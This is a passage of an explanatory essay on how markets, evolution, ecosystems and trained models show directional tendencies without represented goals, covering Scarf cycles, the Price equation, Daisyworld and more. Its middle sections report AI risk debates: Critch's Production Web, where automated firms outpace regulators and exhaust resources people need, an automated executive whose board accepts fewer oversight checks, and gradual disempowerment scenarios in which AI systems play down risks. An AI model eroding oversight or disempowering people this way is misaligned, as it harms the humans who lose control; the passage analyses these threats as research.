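The sum of the squared prices stays constant, here at 6, and so does the product of the prices, here at 2. Supply equals demand only when all three prices are equal. Since the squares sum to 6, each price would then be √2 and the product would be 2.83 instead of 2, so the prices never reach that point. This is circulation without a potential, like the three-state ring, except that here every participant is maximising a utility function.

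As Scarf notes, prices that adjust this way always settle when there is only one consumer. A representative agent therefore cannot stand in for the three traders. Prices also settle if all goods are gross substitutes, meaning a rise in the price of one increases demand for the others.

Scarf found further examples with less extreme preferences and concluded that instability was relatively common, but he left open what this meant for real economies. The instability might help to explain business cycles, or the price rule might be wrong, since it leaves out saving and interest. People's tastes and possessions might also never combine in the ways that produce instability.

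Later experiments tested the prediction with people. *Global instability in experimental general equilibrium* (2004) describes laboratory markets run as double auctions, in which participants could post offers to buy and sell and trade at any time. Nobody announced a common price or adjusted it by a formula, but average prices still circled in the direction Scarf's model predicted, and converged in versions where it predicted convergence.

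Goeree and Lindsay, in *Market design and the stability of general equilibrium*, replicated the circling and then changed the rules. In their "schedule market", each participant submitted a list of the quantities they would buy at various prices, and a computer calculated prices that would balance supply and demand. The calculation follows a rule from the mathematician Stephen Smale:

dp/dt = −(∇z)⁻¹z

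Here ∇z is the matrix that describes how each excess demand responds to each price. The rule makes dz/dt equal to −z, so every excess demand shrinks at a rate proportional to its size, and about 37% of it remains after one unit of time. In the experiments, prices converged quickly. The schedule market was also more efficient than the double auction and divided the gains from trade more equally.

The induced preferences and starting goods were the same in both markets, so the trading rules determined whether prices circled or settled. Zero excess demand is a represented objective only in the schedule market, where a computer searches for prices that achieve it. In the double auction, prices followed their predicted path without anyone or anything representing that path.

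### Can traders combine into an agent?

Soares replied that a group of traders could still be an agent despite the pepper example, because a market could have preferences over who holds what even if it has none over the totals. Wentworth answered with two trades. In the first, Alice loses 1 pepper and Bob gains 2 mushrooms. In the second, Alice gains 3 peppers and Bob loses 2 mushrooms. Together, the trades would leave Alice with 2 more peppers and Bob with no change. But Alice refuses the first and Bob refuses the second, so the market misses a guaranteed gain.

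Wentworth distinguishes this failure from being exploitable. A "money pump" is a series of trades that a system accepts one by one but that leaves it with less than it had at the start. Competition tends to remove systems that can be exploited this way, but he sees no comparable pressure on a system to accept every certain gain. He concludes that aggregates of agents are not, in general, agents themselves.

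Soares replied that capable traders would accept both trades, and Alice would then give Bob a pepper, leaving each of them one pepper ahead. He also imagined traders who cannot pay each other but know that someone will offer them, with equal probability, either "Alice gains $1,000,000 and Bob loses $1" or the reverse. If they agree in advance to accept whichever offer comes, both can expect to become much richer.

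Utility functions alone don't determine how to split such gains. Multiplying all of Alice's utilities by ten would describe the same preferences, so "maximise the total" has no fixed meaning. Soares accepts this and says the traders also need some shared idea of what is fair.

By the end of the dialogue, Wentworth concedes a point about ideal traders, and Soares agrees that many real systems are worse at taking certain gains than at avoiding money pumps. Wentworth's remaining examples are the energy market inside a bacterium and today's financial markets. Their disagreement about real markets is therefore partly empirical and concerns how often traders can find one another, agree on a split and trust each other to keep to it. Partners in a small firm often can, but millions of strangers who trade at a posted price mostly cannot, and their market still has a direction.

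### Price caps

When a government caps a price, the shortage it creates often leads to queues, lower quality or illicit payments. The market can seem to have found a way round the cap, much as the robot lifts the ball over a wall.

Suppose that at a price of P dollars, a town's buyers want 120 − 10P loaves a day, one each, and its bakers supply 20P. Supply equals demand at $4, when the bakers sell 80 loaves. At a cap of $3, they bake only 60, but 90 people want one. The buyer willing to pay the sixtieth-highest price would pay up to $6. If everybody puts the same value on their time, the queue will grow until the wait takes $3 worth of time, because somebody else will find it worth joining while the wait is shorter. Buyers then give up $6 in money and time for each loaf, compared with $4 before the cap.

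If bakers could take side payments without risk, they would earn more per loaf and bake more, until the official price and the side payment together came to the old price of $4. This would happen without anyone trying to restore that price. Buyers would only be considering whether a loaf was worth what it cost them, and bakers would be comparing their income with their expenses.

The case for calling this agency is that the pattern persists, recovers from disruption and responds differently to different obstacles. Someone who assumes that "the market will find another way" will also make some correct predictions without studying any buyers, which on Dennett's view is some support for calling it agency. But the account based on individual buyers predicts more, including the length of the queue and the effect of side payments. It also explains why the result can be so wasteful. In the version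 with queues, people spend $180 worth of time a day waiting, and nobody receives that value. An agent that wanted bread to go to the people who valued it most would have little reason to choose queues.

The pushback would be better evidence of a market-level goal if it included steps that no participant had a reason to take, but economists can explain queues and bribes without such steps. The individual buyers and bakers have goals, but the return of the old price is a directional tendency of the market they form.

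### Robust agent-agnostic processes

Andrew Critch, an AI researcher, applied similar reasoning to the future of the whole economy in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021). A RAAP is robust because it continues after a disturbance, and agent-agnostic because it doesn't much matter who carries out which step. His introductory example is a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the others keep going and the straggler catches up, and different people can lead at different times. But everyone in the group wants to reach the restaurant, so the example doesn't show a direction that no participant wants.

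Critch's main example, a story called the Production Web, is closer to that. It begins when companies adopt software that can do most of a manager's job. Companies that automate less fall behind, which puts pressure on them to automate more. The most automated companies start trading mainly with each other, and within a few years they have replaced almost all their human workers. Goods become cheap and plentiful, which makes it hard to argue in court that the companies are doing harm. Regulators can no longer follow what is happening. By the time people agree that the companies are working against humanity's long-term interests, people depend on the companies too heavily to shut them down. The companies eventually use up or destroy resources that people need to survive, such as farmland, drinking water and oxygen.

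Critch then changes who does what. In one version, software replaces engineers before managers. In another, banks automate to keep up with the companies, and countries with strict regulations loosen them or lose influence. All the versions end the same way because they share a competitive pressure to produce. He describes this pressure as a control loop that favours faster production and eliminates slower production, including production by humans. He declines to call the process an agent because he thinks that would confuse more than it would help. He stresses that some robust agent-agnostic processes are good, and cites a proposal for companies to compete in supplying AI regulation.

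Someone who focuses on the individual companies would try to give each of them a strong preference against harming humanity, while someone who focuses on the process would try to reduce the competitive pressure or make cooperation easier. Critch thinks both approaches are valuable and probably necessary.

Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, objected that the story depends on misaligned companies. A company whose AI did what its shareholders wanted could automate, trade and grow as fast as its rivals, but it would use its wealth to benefit those shareholders and would not knowingly help destroy the air they breathe. The story does describe the companies' real objectives as opaque networks of parameters tuned for productivity. Christiano concluded that the danger comes from those systems, and that competition mainly gives people a reason to use them before they are safe.

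Critch replied that alignment comes in degrees. He imagined an automated chief executive that regularly checks its decisions with the board. The checks slow the company down, so the board asks for fewer of them, even after the system warns that its decisions will fit the board's wishes less closely. Every company's board would prefer that all the companies slow down, but the boards fail to reach an agreement. Christiano answered that it is a standard example of misalignment when a system keeps its board satisfied in the short run while moving away from what the board really wants.

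Christiano and Critch also disagreed about how much companies would lose by looking after people. Christiano gave the example of someone who saves 95% of their income in a world where the average is 99%, and estimated that their share of the world's wealth would fall by about half while the economy grew 10,000-fold. If the growth rate of wealth is proportional to the savings rate, the person's wealth would grow by a factor of 10,000^(95/99), or about 6,900, and their share would fall by only 31%. Competition on these terms has a direction, but it works very slowly. Critch expected a much larger advantage for companies that ignored human values early on.

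Other readers questioned how strong the pressure is. One, who thinks highly of the essay, commented under *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like* that large companies can stay inefficient for a long time and that customers can rebel. Another argued that a few governments control enough of the world economy to force a slowdown, and that honest AI advisers would warn them of the danger. But a third noted that being aligned with a company's share price isn't the same as being aligned with its shareholders. For example, a company can raise its share price by polluting the town where its shareholders live.

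If Christiano is right, the Production Web's direction comes largely from objectives inside the AI systems, though the economy as a whole would still need no objective of its own. The story therefore illustrates how the goals of individual systems can produce a tendency in the whole economy, but it isn't evidence that well-aligned systems would produce the same result.

### Gradual disempowerment

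Jan Kulveit and colleagues developed a broader version of the argument in 2025. They argue that economies, cultures and governments have served people's interests partly because these systems needed people to work, take part and cooperate. As AI replaces people in these roles, that reason weakens. A state that no longer needs its citizens' labour, for example, has less incentive to represent them. AI could also give the state more influence over culture, which would make it harder for citizens to organise against it. Kulveit and colleagues call the result "gradual disempowerment" and think it could become permanent or lead to human extinction. They also think that aligning each AI system with its designers' intentions would not be enough to prevent it.

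In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Tom Davidson, who studies the risks of advanced AI, doubts that it would disempower everyone. He argues that people would still own capital after their labour lost its value. If AI systems earned no wages, all income would go to those owners, and if they did, governments could tax those wages. People would also still decide which cultural products to buy. He agrees that most people might lose power, but expects it to pass to a small group of owners and officials, who would want to protect their position and would be few enough to coordinate. He guesses that scenarios in which technical alignment is solved but all humans still lose power are about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misalignment.

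Replying to another critic, one co-author questioned how much control leaders have even now, because chief executives and prime ministers often serve their institutions' needs in return for some of the power and status. Aligning AI with those institutions would then differ from aligning it with any person.

A defender of the argument offered a simple model with two teams of humans and AI systems. Team A asks its AI to make the team as powerful as possible by the end of the week. Team B asks for the same thing, but insists that its humans stay in charge. The more powerful team then survives. If Team B's condition leaves it even slightly less powerful, Team A survives, and Team A's humans may no longer be in charge.

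The two sides disagree largely because they have different forms of competition in mind. Christiano's less thrifty saver falls behind only slowly, whereas in the two-team model even a tiny disadvantage eliminates a team within a week. Wars, and markets that a single company can dominate, may resemble the two-team model, but most markets today have room for many competitors of unequal efficiency.

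Davidson also sketches a scenario he finds more convincing than he expected. Many companies and countries compete to use AI systems that are slightly misaligned but don't seek power. The people who benefit come to believe using these systems is harmless, and choose ones that play down the risks. More cautious people use less AI, so their share of resources shrinks. Nobody in this scenario is trying to disempower humanity, and the process works by changing what people want as well as what they can afford.

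Nearly all the feedback in these accounts reinforces the loss of influence. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises Kulveit and colleagues for leaving out feedback that would slow it. People might organise against automation, governments might restrict it, and the expectation of powerful AI might itself cause serious conflict. Jedlička thinks such reactions could make the process branch, stop or reverse. They could also fail, but leaving them out of a forecast means assuming part of its conclusion.

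*Who's in Charge?* (2026) proposes an intermediate stage in which people compete against teams of humans and AI assistants before they compete against AI systems acting alone. If those teams were more efficient but their work reflected human values less well, they could spread through the economy while people still appeared to be doing the work. This loss of influence might not be permanent. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts people as permanently disempowered only if they have lost meaningful influence and have no realistic way to recover it. By that definition, a society could depend heavily on AI without being permanently disempowered.

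Researchers have not yet agreed on how to measure the loss. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) calls for a formal framework that defines gradual disempowerment, even within the narrower field of military AI. The paper suggests that a clearer definition might let researchers use forecasting or long-term studies to detect the process early. They could begin with quantities they can already measure, such as the share of national income paid as wages or the share of a company's decisions that a person reviews. Either could fall for years while people kept the power to reverse the decline, so researchers would also need to track whether attempts to take back control still succeed.

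## Evolution and ecosystems: direction produced by selection

Natural selection can move a population in one direction even if its members, unlike traders in a market, want nothing, as is presumably true of grasses. Selection requires only that some variants leave more offspring than others and that offspring resemble their parents.

### The Price equation

George Price, a former chemist and science journalist who took up evolutionary theory in his forties, published a general formula for such changes in 1970. Let z be any measurable trait, such as height, and let w be a parent's fitness, which here means the number of offspring it leaves. From parents to offspring, the average trait changes by

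Δz̄ = [Cov(w, z) + E(wΔz)] / w̄

A bar over a letter marks an average. The covariance, Cov(w, z), measures selection. It is the average of the product wz minus the product of the separate averages, and it is positive when parents with more of the trait leave more offspring. The transmission term, E(wΔz), is the average over all parents of fitness times the difference between the offspring's trait and the parent's. It covers mutation and anything else that makes offspring differ systematically from their parents.

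Suppose a population contains two equally common types of insect that reproduce without sex. The first type leaves 1.0 offspring on average and the second leaves 1.1. If z is 1 for the second type and 0 for the first, the average of z is the second type's share of the population. The average of wz is 0.5 × 1.1, or 0.55. The average fitness is 1.05 and the average of z is 0.5, so their product is 0.525 and the covariance is 0.025. If all offspring are the same type as their parent, the transmission term is zero. Dividing 0.025 by the average fitness of 1.05 gives 0.0238, so the second type goes from 50% to 52.4% of the population in one generation. If the fitnesses stay the same, it will reach 72% after ten generations and 99% after fifty.

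Transmission can reverse this direction. If 5% of the favoured type's offspring mutate into the other type, the transmission term is 0.5 × 1.1 × (−0.05), or −0.0275. This slightly outweighs the selection term, so the favoured type falls to 49.8% even though it still leaves more offspring.

Any forecast made with the equation needs further assumptions. The 72% figure above, for example, depends on the fitnesses staying the same for ten generations. Critics have called the equation empty, and the economist Matthijs van Veelen and colleagues compared it to a footballer's advice that the way to win is to score more goals than the other team. Gardner (2020), in *Price's equation made clear*, replies that a child learning the game needs to know this, and that the equation likewise defines selection without predicting its results. Frank (2012), in *Natural selection. IV. The Price equation*, also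 treats it as an identity, useful because it separates selection from everything else.

The covariance depends only on which parents left more offspring, not on any future outcome. But a breeder who deliberately kept more offspring of one type would produce the same covariance, so the equation can't be used to distinguish natural selection from a plan.

### When chance outweighs selection

Luck also affects how many offspring an animal leaves, which causes genetic drift. *Fruit of Preterition*, an essay that applies evolutionary theory to agency, gives the variance of drift in one generation as roughly p(1 − p)/Nₑ, where p is a type's share of the population and Nₑ is the effective population size, the size of an idealised population with the same amount of random change. For two equally common types and an Nₑ of 100, the standard deviation is 5 percentage points, about twice what selection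 adds in the example.

Over many generations the effect of selection builds up faster than the random scatter, as it does for the biased counter. But a population may not have many generations in which to do this, because genetic drift eventually eliminates one type or the other, and it does so sooner in small populations. As a rule of thumb, selection prevails when the favoured type's advantage s, multiplied by Nₑ, is well above 1. The geneticist Motoo Kimura derived an approximate formula for the probability that a type takes over. For a type that starts at 50% with an advantage of 10%, it gives:

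| Nₑ | s × Nₑ | Probability that the favoured type takes over |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.5 | 62% |
| 10 | 1 | 73% |
| 30 | 3 | 95% |
| 100 | 10 | More than 99.9% |

With an advantage of only 0.1%, the probability in a population of 100 would be 52.5%, barely better than a coin toss. Even harmful variants can spread to a whole population by chance. According to *Longevity and the drift barrier*, this can happen when their disadvantage is smaller than 1/Nₑ.

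Strong selection can determine which genetic variants spread even in small populations. *Genome-Wide Effects of Long-Term Divergent Selection* examined two lines of chickens bred for high and low body weight. The effective population size was only about 35, but even the weakest of the gene regions already linked to weight had a selection coefficient (s) of 0.19, so the product of the two numbers was 6.6. In simulations, the favoured variant always took over in these regions. The outcome was probably less predictable for many genes with smaller effects.

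Genetic drift may also determine where a directional tendency stops. Harmful mutations outnumber beneficial ones, so selection tends to lower the mutation rate. As the rate falls, each further reduction brings a smaller benefit, until the benefit is too small for selection to overcome drift. Drift is weaker in larger populations, so they should reach lower rates. *Phylogenetic divergence of cell biological features* reports that the mutation rate is roughly inversely proportional to effective population size across a thousandfold range. *What sets the mutation rate of a cell type* cautions that drift may not explain the differences among mammals, or even among vertebrates. If the explanation is right, species settle at characteristic mutation rates even though no organism contains a target rate.

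### Fisher's theorem

In 1930 the statistician and geneticist Ronald Fisher published what he called the fundamental theorem of natural selection. He proved a narrower result than the common reading of the theorem, which is that selection always raises a population's average fitness.

Frank (2026), in *Causal attribution by the chain rule*, explains the theorem with the rule for the change in a product. Suppose a gene variant has frequency p and adds b to fitness on average. Its contribution to average fitness is bp, which changes by

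Δ(bp) = bΔp + p′Δb

where p′ is the new frequency. The first term counts only the change in frequency and holds the gene's effect constant. Fisher attributed this part to natural selection. Added up over all genes, with average fitness scaled to 1, it equals the additive genetic variance in fitness, which is the variance that comes from adding up the genes' average effects. A variance can't be negative, so this part of the change never lowers fitness. The second term covers changes in what the genes do for their carriers, and it can be large and negative.

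In the insect example, average fitness rises from 1.05 to 1.0524 in one generation. The effects are constant, so the theorem accounts for the whole rise. If a cold spring then cut every insect's fitness by 1%, the average would fall to 1.042, below the original 1.05, even though selection had contributed the same increase.

Fisher knew this. Grafen (2020), in *A simple completion of Fisher’s fundamental theorem of natural selection*, draws attention to a formula that appears ten pages after the theorem in Fisher's book:

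dM/dt = W − D − M/C

M is average fitness, measured here as the population's growth rate, and W is the additive genetic variance. D is the rate at which the environment deteriorates, and the last term represents crowding. Grafen then builds a more detailed model in which the best value of a trait keeps moving, as it might in a steadily warming climate. The population evolves towards this optimum but ends up following it at a fixed distance. From then on, the improvement from directional selection exactly cancels the environment's deterioration, so average fitness stays constant while selection continues.

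Biologists still disagree about how much the theorem matters. Price and the mathematician Warren Ewens accepted the proof but doubted that a partial change, with the genes' effects held constant, has much biological meaning. Grafen thinks the theorem captures Darwin's idea that selection is an improving process. Frank sees value in both views and compares Fisher's method to gradient descent, the standard way of training AI models, which calculates the effect of changing each parameter while the others are held fixed. Frank also notes that in 1941 Fisher denied ever having written about the evolution of average fitness.

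The theorem has also encouraged biologists to treat organisms as maximizers. *The purpose of adaptation* uses it as the formal basis for saying that organisms will appear to have fitness as their purpose, though they may not achieve it perfectly. But *The Importance of Population Growth and Regulation in Human Life History Evolution* explains that selection maximizes different quantities depending on how crowding limits a population. That analysis assumes that a type's fitness doesn't depend on how common the other types are.

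### Rock-paper-scissors

Without that assumption, selection can go round in circles. Imagine three types that compete as in the children's game, with 1 point for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw. If r, p and s are the shares of rock, paper and scissors in the population, rock scores s − p on average. Its share then changes at the rate

dr/dt = r(s − p)

Similarly, paper changes at the rate p(r − s) and scissors at the rate s(p − r). These are replicator equations, in which each type spreads according to how far its score exceeds the population's average. *Rock-Paper-Scissors, Differential Games and Biological Diversity* (2017) points out that the average is zero in this game, because every win is another player's loss.

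Suppose half the population is rock, with a quarter each of paper and scissors. Paper does best because it meets so much rock, and it spreads until it makes up half the population. Scissors then spread by beating paper, and rock by beating scissors. According to *The Replicator Dynamics of Zero-Sum Games Arise from a Novel Poisson Algebra* (2021), the product of the three shares never changes. Here it is 1/32, but equal shares would give 1/27, so the population never settles into equal shares. The prices in Scarf's three-good market cycle in the same way.

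Fisher's theorem holds throughout. At the starting point, rock, paper and scissors score 0, 0.25 and −0.25. The variance of these scores is about 0.031, so in Fisher's sense selection is raising average fitness at that rate. But as paper spreads, rock does worse, and the changes in all three scores together lower average fitness at exactly the same rate, so average fitness stays constant while the population keeps changing.

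The endless loop requires an infinitely large population. In a finite one, as *Stochastic evolutionary game dynamics* (2008) explains, random changes tend to widen the swings between types until one type disappears. If scissors disappear first, paper then eliminates rock. This would not show that paper was the best type, since scissors would have beaten it.

Male side-blotched lizards in California play a version of this game. Aggressive males with orange throats defend large territories and take space from blue-throated males. Yellow-throated males resemble females and sneak into the orange males' territories to mate. Blue males guard their mates and cooperate with their neighbours, which keeps the yellow males out. In *Evolutionary games, climate and the generation of diversity*, Friedman, Magnani and colleagues (2017) fitted replicator equations to more than twenty years of counts from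 one natural population. They also used counts from three populations that researchers had started with different mixtures of colours.

The fitted equations confirmed the cycle of winners and reproduced the observed four- to five-year swings. But unlike in the idealised game, each colour did worst when it was common. This pulls the population towards a stable mixture of all three, so the lizards' cycle, unlike the mathematical one, would not continue by itself. Hot summers affected the colours differently, and within ten generations the weather had synchronised the separate populations' cycles.

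Friedman and colleagues assumed that three gene variants determine throat colour. Corl and colleagues, in *The genetics evolution and maintenance of a biological rock paper scissors game* (2026), have since found only two. The third colour arises because animals with one of these variants can develop in different ways. This changes how colours pass from parents to offspring, and therefore the transmission part of the calculation, but Corl and colleagues also found rock-paper-scissors dynamics.

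### Passive and driven trends

The fossil record contains trends lasting many millions of years, such as increases in the average size or complexity of animals. Selection for large size within populations would produce such a trend, but so would several other processes. The biologist Daniel McShea proposed a way to classify them in *Mechanisms of Large-Scale Evolutionary Trends* (1994). In his classification, as described in the introductory article *Evolutionary Trends*, a trend is driven if the forces on different lineages mostly point the same way, and passive if they don't. The usual example of a passive trend is a group that starts near the smallest workable size, so its average can only go up, like the unbiased counter above a floor.

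One of the three tests McShea proposed tracks the smallest members of the group. In a driven trend the minimum should rise along with the average, while in a passive trend it should stay close to the lower limit.

Another test compares ancestors with their descendants. If increases are clearly more common than decreases, the trend is driven. The descendants of a species at the minimum size or complexity can only become larger or more complex, whatever the cause, so *Evolutionary Trends* recommends starting from a more recent ancestor of intermediate complexity.

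The remaining test uses the size distribution of a subgroup well above the floor. A passive trend usually gives the whole group a lopsided distribution, with many small species and a long tail of large ones. A subgroup from the middle of that tail should have a roughly symmetrical distribution, because the floor is too far away to constrain it. If the subgroup is lopsided in the same direction as the whole group, something other than the floor is probably responsible.

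In *Cope's Rule and the Dynamics of Body Mass Evolution in North American Fossil Mammals* (1998), John Alroy compared older and newer species in a dataset of 1,534 fossil mammal species. New species were on average 9.1% heavier than older species in the same genus. At that rate, a lineage's weight would double in about eight successive species. The average increase suggests a driven trend, while the smallest mammals stayed about the same size throughout, which is the sign of a passive one. Alroy attributes both patterns to a bias toward larger size that was strong in large mammals and close to zero in small ones.

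The tests can also miss a cause. Noel Heim and colleagues (2015), in *Cope's Rule in the Evolution of Marine Animals*, measured 17,208 genera from the past 542 million years. The animals' average volume grew 150-fold and the maximum more than 100,000-fold, while the minimum fell by less than a factor of ten. The minimum test would again point to a passive trend, but unbiased change from a small starting size could not reproduce the pattern. Most of the increase came from classes of animals that were already large and produced more new genera than the others. Average size can therefore rise greatly without a general tendency for animals to become larger than their ancestors.

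A trend can also be driven at one scale and passive at another. *Evolutionary Trends* describes a case in which every lineage has a consistent bias, but some are biased upwards and others downwards. The group's average may then rise only because there is a floor. Partly for such reasons, Wang (2001), in *Quantifying Passive and Driven Large-Scale Evolutionary Trends*, divides each trend into driven and passive portions rather than labelling the whole trend one or the other. Wang applied the method to the size of fossil rodents and the muscles of brachiopods, which are clam-like shellfish.

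Even an entirely driven trend isn't evidence of a goal, because predators, climate or a bias in mutation can all bias the steps.

### Daisyworld

Ecosystems sometimes appear to regulate their surroundings. James Lovelock suggested in the 1970s that living things keep the Earth suitable for life, and critics asked how organisms could do this without foresight or planning. Andrew Watson and Lovelock (1983) replied with a model in *Biological homeostasis of the global environment*.

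Daisyworld is an imaginary planet on which only black and white daisies grow. Black daisies absorb sunlight and warm their surroundings, while white ones reflect it and keep theirs cool. Both kinds grow best at 22.5°C. At a local temperature T, their growth rate is

β = 1 − 0.003265(22.5 − T)²

which falls to zero at about 5°C and 40°C. A daisy can only grow on bare ground, so the growth rate per daisy is β multiplied by the bare fraction of the planet. All daisies die at a rate of 0.3.

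Under a dim sun, black daisies have the advantage because they keep themselves warm. As they spread, they warm the whole planet. Under a bright sun, white daisies spread and cool it. When both kinds are present and their numbers are steady, they must have the same growth rate. With Watson and Lovelock's figures, black patches are 10°C warmer than white ones, so the growth rates match only if the black patches are at 27.5°C and the white ones at 17.5°C. Solving the equations for three strengths of sunlight gives the following results.

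| Sunlight (1 = standard) | Temperature without daisies | Temperature with daisies | Black cover | White cover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 10.6°C | 24.6°C | 55% | 12% |
| 1.0 | 26.9°C | 21.9°C | 27% | 40% |
| 1.2 | 40.9°C | 20.1°C | 10% | 58% |

When sunlight increases by half, the lifeless planet warms by 30°C, while the planet with daisies cools by 4.5°C. Nothing on Daisyworld compares the temperature with a stored target, as a thermostat does. The 22.5°C in the equation is the temperature at which daisies grow best. Daisies warm or cool the planet only as a side effect of their colour, and don't act to bring that temperature about.

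The regulation also has a limit. When sunlight reaches about 1.56 times the standard, even the white daisies can't keep cool enough. They die out, and the temperature jumps from about 31°C to 62°C. The bare planet is then far too hot for white daisies to grow again until sunlight falls to about 1.22 times the standard.

Daisyworld is moderately retargetable in Flint's sense. If both kinds of daisy grew best at 27.5°C, the planet would settle at about 28°C under standard sunlight instead of 22°C. As with Flint's tree, the change has to happen in many places at once, because there is no single memory cell to alter.

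Critics objected to this fixed growth curve. In *Darwinian Daisyworld* (1998), David Robertson and Jennifer Robinson let the daisies evolve to grow best at whatever temperature they experienced. The daisies then adapted to the changing climate and largely stopped regulating it. Timothy Lenton and Lovelock replied in 2000 that real organisms can adapt only within limits, and that regulation returns if the model includes those limits. The model therefore shows that regulation can occur without a represented set point, but it can't show whether the Earth's climate works this way.

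### What competition minimizes

The ecologist Robert MacArthur found that some communities of competing species behave as though they were minimizing a quantity. *Species packing and competitive equilibrium for many species* (1970) describes consumers that share renewable foods. If two species of bird eat the same seeds, each leaves less for the other. In MacArthur's model, the strength of this effect depends on how much of each food both species eat, so the two species affect each other equally.

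Suppose two species have populations x and y, and that their growth rates per bird are proportional to 30 − x − ½y and 30 − y − ½x. Now define

Q = ½x² + ½y² + ½xy − 30x − 30y

Q changes with x at the rate x + ½y − 30, which is the first species' growth rate with the sign reversed. Any growth or decline in that species therefore lowers Q, and the same is true of the second. If each species starts with 10 birds, Q falls from −450 to −600, and the populations stop changing at 20 each. Q is a potential function for the community, though no bird could calculate it or would gain anything by lowering it.

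MacArthur interpreted the minimized quantity, apart from a term for the consumers' upkeep, as the mismatch between what the resources can produce and what the consumers take. In *The Minimum Environmental Perturbation Principle* (2020), Robert Marsland, Wenping Cui and Pankaj Mehta extended the result to a wider class of models. They found that, of the states in which no species can still grow, such communities settle in the one that disturbs the environment least. Each species in the model grows whenever it has enough food, so this outcome doesn't depend on any species restraining itself.

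The result depends on symmetry, meaning that competitors affect each other equally. A plant that poisons another, for example, may do much more harm than it suffers. With only two competitors, measuring their populations in different units can make the effects equal. With three, this works only if multiplying the strengths of the effects around the loop gives the same number in both directions, which is the same kind of condition as the loop test for detailed balance.

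*Nonlinear Aspects of Competition Between Three Species* (1975), by Robert May and Warren Leonard, studies a case that fails this condition. Suppose species A harms B, B harms C and C harms A with a strength of 1.5, while the effects in the opposite direction have a strength of 0.5. Each species limits its own growth with a strength of 1. The effects multiply to 3.375 in the first direction and 0.125 in the other. The total population settles, and the three species then follow the rock-paper-scissors equations and take turns being common. Like the three-state ring, this community has no potential function. If the stronger effect rises a little above 1.5, the swings grow, and each species in turn comes closer to extinction.

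### Can evolution or organisms have goals?

Biologists often write as though organisms had goals, and sometimes as though natural selection did. The philosopher Samir Okasha examines both habits in *Agents and Goals in Evolution* (2018). When biologists treat an organism as an agent, they see its traits as means to an end, such as survival or reproduction. When they treat selection as an agent, they imagine "Mother Nature" choosing the best available variant.

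Okasha finds much less justification for the second habit. Someone who chooses the best available option at every step should end up no worse off, at least if the options keep their value. The same need not be true of selection when fitness depends on what others are doing. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, selection replaces each winner with a type that an earlier winner would have beaten.

In Okasha's view, treating an organism as an agent can be reasonable if its traits have "unity of purpose", meaning they evolved because they contribute to the same overall goal. Not every organism fully meets this condition. Some mice carry a group of genes called the t haplotype, which a male carrier can pass to 90% or more of his offspring instead of the usual half. Two copies typically kill a mouse before birth or leave a male sterile. Because these genes and the rest of the mouse's genome don't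 serve the same goal, it becomes unclear whose interests the "agent" is pursuing.

A system can have unity of purpose without representing a goal. A tree's roots, leaves and bark all contribute to its survival and reproduction, so under Okasha's condition biologists can treat it as if it had a goal. A person torn between two ambitions represents both but may have less unity of purpose than the tree.

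McShea goes further and counts many of these systems as literally goal-directed. *Upper-Directed Systems* (McShea, 2012) starts from two features of apparently purposeful behaviour, persistence (returning to a path after a disturbance) and plasticity (finding the same path from different starting points). McShea explains both by a larger structure that surrounds the moving object and guides it without determining every step. For example, a bacterium swimming towards food is inside a chemical gradient that extends well beyond it. If something knocks the bacterium off course, the gradient still surrounds it and can guide it back.

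McShea applies this account to homing torpedoes, thermostats, developing embryos and evolution itself. A population that follows a moving optimum, as in Grafen's model, would count as goal-directed because its environment guides it. Gunnar Babcock and McShea developed the idea in *An Externalist Teleology* (2021), where they argue that the guidance always comes from an external field, even in living things. This meaning of "goal-directed" is much broader than selecting actions because of their outcomes.

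One reason to resist McShea's theory is its breadth, since he deliberately groups organisms with thermostats. Miguel García-Valdecasas and Terrence Deacon, in *Origins of Biological Teleology* (2024), hold that a theory of purpose in biology must explain how organisms differ from thermostats and from processes that merely increase entropy. Matteo Mossio and Leonardo Bich, in *What Makes Biological Organisation Teleological?* (2017), locate purpose inside the organism, whose parts and activities maintain the conditions for its own existence. Bacteria maintain themselves in this way, unlike torpedoes.

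The external field also can't be the whole explanation. If a mutation disables a bacterium's receptors, the bacterium will swim at random through the same gradient that guides its neighbours. McShea can reply that the receptors only enable the bacterium to respond, while the gradient supplies the direction. That reply is less convincing when applied to a person planning a journey to a city they have never seen. McShea treats human wants as the larger structure that guides a person's thoughts and actions, but those wants are inside the person and look very much like represented objectives.

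Daisyworld poses another problem for the theory. Its temperature has persistence and plasticity, but the main outside influence is the sun, which pushes the planet away from the temperature it returns to as it brightens. McShea could treat the planet's climate as the field that guides the daisies, although the daisies also produce that climate, so the guidance runs in both directions, and neither the daisies nor the planet contains a target.

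## Trained models: biases fixed in the weights

A language model's weights are the billions of numbers that turn its input into probabilities for the next word. Developers adjust the weights during training and then normally leave them fixed, so everyone who uses that version gets the same ones. If training has made one kind of answer a little too likely, that bias affects every conversation where that kind of answer could occur.

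### Prediction copies the data

Training usually starts with predicting the next word in human writing. The model assigns a probability to each possible word, and its penalty is minus the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the word that actually follows. Suppose a certain phrase continues with "he" in 70% of the training text and with "she" in 30%. If the model gives "he" a probability of q and "she" a probability of 1 − q, its average penalty is −0.7 ln q − 0.3 ln(1 − q). The penalty is lowest at q = 0.7, where it is 0.611, compared with 0.693 at q = 0.5. Training therefore pushes the model towards the imbalance in the data, even if nobody wants the model to have it.

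As *AI biases as asymmetries* points out, a language model couldn't work without such imbalances, because its internal representations of words record which words tend to occur together. Models pick up social attitudes through the same process. In *Generative language models exhibit social identity biases*, Hu, Kyrychenko and colleagues (2024) had 77 models complete sentences that began with phrases such as "We are". For nearly all the base models, which had been trained only to predict text, the completions described "us" favorably and "them" unfavorably, as people often do. It would be strange to attribute group loyalty to these models, since they continued sentences the way people in their training data tend to.

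### Reward need not become the model's aim

Developers then usually add reinforcement learning. The model produces an answer, a grader gives the answer a number called the reward, and training changes the weights to make highly rewarded answers more likely. Alex Turner's *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) gives the best-known argument against concluding that the finished model wants reward. In a footnote, Turner credits an earlier essay, *Utility ≠ Reward*, with the observation that reward can optimize an agent without the agent optimizing for reward.

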